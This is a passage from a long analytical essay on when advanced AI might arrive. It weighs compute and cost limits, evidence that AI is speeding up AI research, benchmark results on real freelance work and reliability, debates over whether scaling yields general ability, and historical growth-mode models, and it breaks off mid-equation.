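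Money may be the tightest limit. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost half a billion dollars in 2025 would cost about $260 billion in 2030 and more than the world's annual output in 2035. Companies can still afford a few more such increases. In February 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected $175 to $185 billion. Much of this was for AI, and either budget could cover hundreds of training runs at the 2025 cost.

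Customers are also paying more. Excluding Google's Gemini, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* As long as revenue grows faster than the cost of training, companies can pay for larger training runs out of sales. But revenue can't keep growing this fast for long either. An industry with $100 billion in annual revenue, growing 3.5-fold a year, would take in more than all the world's wages, very roughly $60 trillion, in just over five years. Customers would pay that much only if AI were already doing most of the world's work. So revenue growth will either slow in the early 2030s or continue because something close to advanced AI already exists.

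### Decided by 2030, or decades away?

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued from these limits that the chance of developing advanced AI in any one year should be unusually high until about 2030 and much lower afterwards. Compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the number of AI researchers were all growing very fast, and Todd expected this to continue until roughly 2030. After that, each further step would need too large a share of the world's money, electricity and chip factories, and the field would run out of new people to hire. Either AI would by then be good enough to pay for its own expansion and help with its own research, or progress would slow a lot.

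Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argued the same year that advanced AI was still several decades away. In his view, each major new ability since 2012 had come with an enormous increase in compute. Abilities that machines still lacked, such as carrying out long projects and coping with unfamiliar situations, might each need another such increase, and only a few more were affordable before growth slowed. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could make up for the slower growth in compute, because they would still need data from the outside world and computers for their experiments. He estimated that remote work would be fully automated around 2045.

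Progress since then has weakened Erdil's point about long projects, at least in software, where time horizons have grown from two hours to a working week. But 2045 is well inside the fifty-year window. Although Todd and Erdil disagreed sharply in 2025 about whether advanced AI was close, both could have accepted the conclusion of the argument from history.

Their disagreement depends partly on how much compute would grow after 2030. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, and companies then spend a constant share of an economy growing 3% a year on training compute. After 2030, compute would grow only as fast as economic growth and better chips allow.

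| Yearly improvement in chips per dollar after 2030 | Growth in compute, 2031 to 2076 | Share of all doublings from now to 2076 that come by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, as since 2023 | 360 million times | 25% |
| 20% | 17,000 times | 40% |
| 10% | 300 times | 53% |

If every doubling of compute has the same chance of producing advanced AI, Todd is right that the next four years matter far more than any later four. Each year before 2031 contains between four and thirteen times as many doublings as a year after it. But in the first two rows, most of the doublings come later because there are many more later years. The slower decades would add little only if chips also nearly stopped improving. That might happen, since it would be extraordinary for chips to keep improving by 49% a year for another half-century, and nobody can tell from the chips of 2026 where the improvement would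 end.

### When a method runs out

In his speech, Gates allowed for a ceiling but assumed that researchers could find a new paradigm. AI researchers have always found one so far, though not always quickly. After search programs disappointed people in the early 1970s, expert systems became popular within about ten years. Expert systems fell out of favour in the late 1980s, and deep learning took over more than twenty years later. The most recent shift, to reasoning models in 2024, happened without a delay.

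Chips have a similar history. Processors stopped getting much faster at single calculations in about 2005, and manufacturers turned to doing many calculations at once, which happened to suit neural networks. Passenger aircraft, by contrast, became much faster until the first jets, but today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as those from 1960. Concorde, which was faster, stopped flying in 2003. People who study only fields that are still advancing will find that a new method always turned up, because the fields where none did have stopped advancing.

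The neuroscientist thought deep learning would be especially hard to get past. Companies pay for small improvements over their competitors, and most papers at the main conferences compare scores without examining what the networks have learned. Researchers who got stuck would then have little understanding to build on. Gates replied that people who were really stuck would start trying to understand the networks, and the neuroscientist said one would certainly hope so. A fifty-year window has room for one wait as long as the one before deep learning, but two would take up nearly all of it.

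### AI speeding up AI research

All these limits assume that people do the research, but machines might do it instead. In 1964 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off such an explosion.

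The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's November study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks going through internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

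The recent pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. The overall estimate is about twice the historical pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

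METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably helped to start it in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

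1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
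3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. That brings the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calls the final figure very uncertain. That figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

This kind of acceleration matters to the limits because it came without faster growth in training compute. If AI can replace the growth in the number of human researchers, which Todd expected to end around 2030, progress need not slow as much as his argument implies. AI could also help search for a new method if the present one levels off.

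### The forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. For a while, progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

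The METR study changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after the study, converts its result into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Simple arithmetic gives about the same speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it 1.72 times as fast.

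Their target is a "superhuman AI researcher". They define it roughly as the point at which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
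| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the benefit from each extra point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to advanced AI, would exist before 2028.

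The dates rely heavily on the same company's figures, so they are less independent than they look. Most of the simple methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, while the full model includes it and gives the earliest date.

The group's own model had not predicted this. In forecasts less than three months old, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. In the simulated futures that did reach 1.7, AI's research judgement usually already matched a median researcher's in September, so the model implied that a large speed-up would come only once AI was good at choosing what to study. The group considered changing the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. It then used the same model for one of its new dates, after removing the simulated futures that did not match the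 new evidence. That is sensible if the model's structure is sound, but much less helpful if the structure is what failed.

Other forecasters were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes. Mowshowitz took the study seriously too, but changed his forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small differences in how fast growth accelerates can shift the date a lot.

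### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic said that it redacted parts of the METR study because the information could help other developers. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need in order to know whether the faster pace can last. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

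According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but admitted in a private version that METR was allowed to read that the factor might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In this case, at least, the private evidence suggested more acceleration than the public version did.

Self-reports are weaker evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. Measures of output can mislead too. Anthropic's *When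 AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The twelvefold figure that fits Cotra's calculation so well is a self-report, so the match is weak evidence.

Even if progress accelerates, it won't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and further progress takes exponentially more money and compute.

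In a simple model of the disagreement, each improvement in AI speeds up research and so leads to a further improvement f times as large. If f is below 1, the improvements shrink and add up to 1/(1 − f) times the original one. If f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. On this reading, Naam's estimate puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived implies an f of about 0.4, which is well above Naam's range but less than half of what an explosion requires.

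Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's study now contradicts this. The more important disagreement is about whether f will rise or fall. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research, which Lifland and colleagues expect to happen within months. It should fall as good ideas become harder to find. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see signs of this in the rising cost of each unit of progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has suddenly become so good at, because researchers can check the results and AI can practise on them thousands of times. However, a computer can check a proof very quickly, whereas testing a new training method can require many scarce chips.

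Naam's conclusion is not an argument against advanced AI within fifty years. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even without an explosion, he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

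## Whether more of the same would produce general ability

Fast progress supports the argument from history only if it is progress towards a general system. One of the field's oldest objections is that it might not be, because a program can keep getting better at the tasks it already does without getting any closer to doing others.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who predicted in 1965 that early optimism about AI would fade, credited this objection to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who called the mistake the "first step fallacy". In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012), he compares the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Some researchers thought Dreyfus's own arguments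 were fallacious. Seymour Papert answered his early criticisms in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

The reasoning that Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel objected to goes like this:

1. A machine can now do something that takes intelligence when people do it.
2. Machines can do more such things every year.
3. Therefore machines are on the way to general intelligence and will get there if the work continues.

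Past progress in AI doesn't show that more of the same would produce general ability unless the remaining obstacles are of the same kind as those already overcome. Dreyfus thought that calling something a first step assumes that the last step will succeed. He also wrote that there was no reason to believe AI was even possible, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim.

The monkey example is persuasive because we know that trees stop growing and that rockets work differently. Nobody knows anything comparable about deep learning. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could not have reached the moon either, because wings and propellers need air, but people landed there 66 years later in a rocket. Someone who expected aeroplanes to lead to a moon landing within a lifetime would have been wrong about the method but right about the timing. So the objection weakens the claim that present methods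 will suffice much more than it weakens the claim that advanced AI will arrive within fifty years by some route.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the first-step fallacy as one of four mistakes that make people overconfident about AI. Another is assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Chess turned out to be much easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement, which seems easy to people because they are unaware of how much their brains do when they walk. A third is taking the names of programs and tests literally. In 1976 Drew McDermott advised programmers who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they still believed that it understood anything. Mitchell gives a similar warning about tests with names like "reading comprehension", on which programs had beaten people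 without being able to read in any general sense. The fourth mistake is thinking that intelligence is all in the brain.

Only a general system would refute the first-step objection completely, but weaker evidence can count against it. If critics say in advance that the present method cannot produce a particular ability, and it then does, they were wrong about that obstacle. The objection also weakens if a single system improves at many unrelated kinds of work, which Deep Blue never did. It gets stronger if scores rise only where a computer can check the answers. A critic who names a new missing ability after each success is making no prediction that could be refuted.

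### Abilities that critics said were missing

Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, so it is possible to check much of her list against what has happened since.

She called deep learning systems brittle, meaning they make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from their training. One cause is shortcut learning. For example, a network that has seen cows only in fields may learn to recognise the grass rather than the cows. Leading models in 2026 are far more reliable than those of 2021, but they still sometimes fail at questions most people find easy.

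Learning from a few examples was another weakness. Mitchell noted that people can use what they have learned in a new setting, and that getting machines to do this was still an open problem. GPT-3 could already pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its instructions, but only after training on 300 billion word-pieces, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. Models still need far more text than children do. But a company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, so this inefficiency matters less for the argument than it might seem.

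The most serious gap is probably continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience over months or years. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and training it further on new material tends to overwrite some of what it knew. On the ten-part test that some researchers use to define AGI, GPT-5 scored close to zero for storing new long-term memories. AI agents can partly make up for this by writing notes and reading them later. The best time horizons have reached about a working week, so losing track doesn't prevent agents from completing some long tasks. But there is much less evidence about whether notes can replace what an employee learns in a year.

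In 2021 the standard example of a physical skill that AI lacked was driving. Several companies had promised self-driving cars for 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and general-purpose models have started to work with robots. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic 2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", and *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford 2026) reports that independent evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra a robot arm. None of this is close to what a plumber does. But advanced AI, as the argument defines it, has to do only the cognitive part of present jobs, so clumsy robots alone would not rule it out.

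They would matter more if thinking itself depended on having a body, as Mitchell suspected. She cited evidence from psychology and linguistics that people build many abstract ideas out of physical experience. That may well be true of people, but systems without bodies proved major theorems in 2026, so at least one very abstract kind of thinking doesn't require a body.

Mitchell also thought that machines lacked the basic grasp of space, time and cause that human infants have, and that nobody knew how to provide it. The evidence on cause is now mixed. To fix a fault in a program, a model has to find out what caused it, and the best models are very good at this. They can do much worse with pictures. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling ploughs are bearing the load. The chains are visibly taut, but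 GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they hung slack. Elorian chose the example to illustrate its test, so we can't infer from it how common such mistakes are.

### What AI researchers think of scaling

Many researchers share the doubts about present methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), and 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, told New Scientist that the huge investment in scaling was misplaced without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

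According to The Decoder, about 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij reports that only 19% worked for companies, so the survey is weak evidence of what people at the leading AI companies expected. The survey came out in March 2025, only six months after the first widely known reasoning model, so most of the evidence from such models came later.

It isn't clear what the respondents were ruling out. TechSpot says the question was about more computing power and data, but "current AI approaches" could easily include reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have produced much of the progress since. A respondent who expects AGI to come from today's methods plus one new idea about memory could reasonably have answered either way.

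More importantly, AAAI did not ask respondents when they expected AGI to arrive, whether from present approaches or new ones. Suppose a respondent gives present approaches a 20% chance of producing it within fifty years and, if they fail, gives some new approach a 50% chance of doing so in time. This person belongs to the 76%, but puts the overall chance at 60% (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). If they gave the new approach only a 10% chance, the total would be 28%. The survey doesn't help choose between these totals, because they depend on how quickly researchers would find a replacement.

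The doubters may also affect how hard people try to build general AI. Van der Weij notes that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This fits the neuroscientist's point to Gates that AI research can flourish without aiming at general AI.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most tests of AI use short tasks with answers that are easy to mark, and these are the tasks on which, according to the first-step objection, we should expect misleading success. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much harder to dismiss in this way. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. They include architectural plans, video, product design, music production and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200,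 and a few had taken more than 100 hours.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and accompanying files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Scoring each requirement separately had not worked well, because a design could meet them all and still look amateurish.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, earning $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and more than a third to be incomplete. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next.

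By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November Anthropic announced scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had grown more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Some of this growth came from a better setup around the models. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. This makes it hard to say how much the models themselves improved. But Mazeika and colleagues had traced many of the 2025 failures to agents that could not check their own work, and having another agent check it fixed part of the problem. Those failures were therefore partly due to the lack of a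 checking procedure, rather than wholly to a lack of ability.

The index is good evidence against the strongest version of the first-step objection. Its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, and the agents that improved so quickly run on general-purpose models that also write software and prove theorems. A technique that worked for only one kind of task could not have raised the score to 41.3%. Still, an overall score can hide large differences between fields. The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, writing and data, and an agent could double its score by mastering those fields without getting any better at architecture.

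The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026 (a 41% success rate), a factor of 27. If they rise by the same factor over the next thirteen months, the success rate will reach 95% by the end of 2027. That may not happen, especially since some of the gain came from introducing larger budgets and better checking, and the gain from first introducing them can't be repeated. But anyone who expects a permanent barrier in this kind of work now has to say at what success rate above 41% progress will stop.

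Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace all remote workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), teamwork (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). The excluded work depends heavily on memory and judgement over long periods, and there is the least evidence that AI has these abilities.

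According to 新智元, the time a person needed for a project in the index was a poor predictor of whether an agent would succeed. A time horizon of a working week in software therefore doesn't imply a similar horizon in design or administration.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that was closer to a job. Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks that the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee. These standards reflect the preferences of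 one small research organisation, but most employers presumably have preferences of their own, and many would not keep an employee who got only two-thirds of the work right.

### Humanity's First Exam

Employers also care whether a worker gets simple things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that are easy for most people. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and for the strictest score a model has to answer all four correctly on repeated attempts.

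The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% on the strictest score. They solved every family when they had four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently.

Random mistakes alone would account for much of the drop from 97% to 86%. A model that makes them 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. If a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, the same model will succeed only about one time in twenty. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that work without supervision. But if the model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will succeed about three times in four. This is presumably why the checking agent on the Remote Labor Index helped.

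Checking works less well when a model makes the same mistake every time, as all three models did with the plough chains. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text, and a model that misreads a picture can still be wrong after reasoning at length.

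The test makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also provides very little evidence about the supposed gap in reasoning about cause and effect, which only two of the 136 families cover. It does show that a system can prove theorems beyond any mathematician and still miscount mugs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that general intelligence is a single quantity that rises with every success. But this is not evidence of a permanent barrier. On the strictest score, one of the weaker models got only 18.6% while the best got 92.4%, which suggests that reliability improves along with other abilities.

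### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some researchers think the whole objection is out of date. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, and conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, and their two co-authors work on computer science and language.

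They mainly argue that we should judge machines by the kind of evidence we use for people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of this evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's test. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which would be unfair to demand because hardly anyone achieves it. Chen and colleagues argued in February that leading models had already reached the first two levels. The proofs from the following autumn are good evidence that models have reached the third, at least in mathematics.

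In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success", a phrase from a reader's notes on the commentary. The criticism applies fairly to some sceptics. Someone who said in 2021 that deep learning could never do original mathematics, and who now says that mathematics was never a relevant test, has not learned from the mistake.

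But the same evidence may show less about a machine than about a person. A gold medal in mathematics is a good sign that someone can also count mugs, because we know a lot about which abilities occur together in people. These patterns are different in language models, so success on hard problems is weaker evidence that a model can do the easy ones.

Tests of ordinary work give another reason for doubt. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks in more than 50 industries. That was in July, and newer models would probably do better. Chen and colleagues could also reply that no person could do the work of 50 industries, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. This seems right, but most people could learn a fair number of those jobs in a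 few years. The dispute then returns to continual learning, because it is unclear whether a model could do the same without its developers retraining it.

Chen and colleagues could be right about general intelligence even if advanced AI has not arrived, because their standard requires much less than doing the cognitive work of essentially all jobs. If they are right, Dreyfus was wrong to doubt that the early steps led anywhere, but general intelligence in their sense is still not enough to replace an office full of people. Herbert Simon was already using the ability to do people's jobs as a standard in 1960, so asking for it now is not a retreat to a new one.

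## Agriculture and industry as precedents

Someone may accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that machines could do nearly everyone's job by the 2070s, because the world doesn't usually change that much in fifty years. Gates's remark about the past 10,000 years addresses this doubt. Human life has changed radically at least twice in that time, with farming and then with the Industrial Revolution, so it could presumably do so again. Some economists and forecasters have also used the history of growth to estimate when the next such change will come.

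### How farming and industry began

After the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. They grew wheat and barley in the Middle East, rice and millet in China, squash and later maize in Mexico, potatoes in the Andes, and taro and bananas in New Guinea. The change was too gradual for anyone living through it to notice a revolution. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, while domesticated wheat keeps it until threshing. In the Middle East, the domesticated kind took some two or three thousand years to replace the wild kind in farmers' fields.

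Peoples who had no contact with one another all invented farming within a few thousand years, so it was probably a likely development once the climate had become warm and stable. There is no such evidence for the Industrial Revolution, which began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and was then copied by other countries. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, gives an important role to institutions such as property rights, so industrialization might have come much later if those institutions had developed later.

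Before industrialization, better techniques mostly increased the population rather than income per head. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that in the centuries up to 1500, more productive land and better technology had no significant effect on income per head. DeLong (1998) estimates that the world's population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 6 billion at the end of the twentieth century. He estimates that output per head grew by perhaps 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1800, and by roughly 1% a year after that.

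The early figures are largely guesswork. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, quotes one historical database's margins of error for population: 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement isn't very reassuring, because researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

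### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used this history to make a forecast in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000). He took DeLong's estimates of world economic output and replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points going back to 2 million BC.

Hanson treated this record as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Each mode is an exponential curve. A faster curve starts out too small to matter, then overtakes the slower one. To combine two curves x and y, Hanson preferred this formula:

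output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* controls how abrupt the change is. A large value makes the change sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. If *a* is 1, the formula adds the curves. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other.

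| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start of the data) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

These figures support Gates's impression that little used to change within a lifetime. An economy that doubles every 909 years grows by less than 5% in sixty years.

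Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode of growth were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called such results fantastic, but pointed out that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

To estimate when the next mode might begin, Hanson assumed that industry would last for about as much growth as some earlier mode had. The answer depends on which earlier mode, on how to measure the growth, and on whether to use the formula above or simply add four curves together:

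| Method | Possible dates for the next mode |
|---|---|
| Four curves added together | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| Preferred formula, counting doublings of total output | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| Preferred formula, counting doublings of the leading mode's own curve | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |

The last date in each row comes from treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode. Five of the ten dates fall between now and 2076, but three had already passed when Hanson published them. Hanson concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century, though the abstract of a later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

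Hanson's other writing from 1998 shows how uncertain the dates are. In a message that June, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that a faster growth mode might begin "within the next 50 years or so". In an essay dated the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used a different growth model and put the change about 150 years away.

The model's numbers have problems too. Hanson took one of his two prehistoric figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, from a 1984 paper. Roodman noticed that multiplying the paper's figures for inhabited area and population density gives 9.65 million. If that were right, the population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and the model's doubling time of 224,000 years would be meaningless.

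The preferred formula also implies that the world economy should have been growing by nearly 6% a year around 2020, and speeding up towards 11.6%. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Hanson already thought the formula's dates less reliable than its growth rates, because when he tested it on data up to 1900, it put the arrival of industry forty years later than it did with the full data. The slower growth since 2000 now makes its growth rate for industry look doubtful as well.

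### Counting in years or in doublings

Suppose a new growth mode is equally likely to begin in any year. There have been two in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC, or one every 6,000 years, so the chance of another in the next fifty years is about 0.8%. Counting from 2 million BC instead lowers the chance to 0.005%.

Now suppose every doubling of output has the same chance of bringing a new growth mode. Hanson's figures, brought up to date, give about 27 doublings since 2 million BC, and two new modes began in that time. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, it will double 2.6 times in the next half-century, and the chance of a new mode is about 18%.

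Hanson made a stronger assumption, that each mode lasts for a typical number of doublings. Foraging lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry has already lasted for more than ten, so on his assumption a new mode is overdue.

The same two events therefore support a chance of less than 1%, a chance of nearly one in five, or the view that the change should already have happened. The record seems at first to favour doublings, because foraging lasted about 290 times as long as farming. If the chance were the same every year, two waits that unequal would occur less than once in a hundred tries.

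But this result depends on starting the count 2 million years ago. Roodman thinks it may be better to start with language, which appeared perhaps 50,000 years ago and let people share ideas much more easily. Counted from there, the wait for farming was only about six times as long as the wait for industry, and if the yearly chance were constant, waits at least that unequal would occur more than a quarter of the time. The later start also removes the match in doublings. On the usual estimates, the population grew only from 3.3 million in 25,000 BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, so foragers with language probably went through less than one doubling before farming began.

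People also thought of counting in doublings only after they knew about the shifts to agriculture and industry. Any quantity whose growth has sped up, such as the number of inventions or the number of people who have ever lived, could be made to fit two events about as well. Only more cases could show whether doublings are the right measure, and there are none.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Other researchers describe the same history as one continuous acceleration. Their basic equation for the size y of a population or an economy is:

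dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B)

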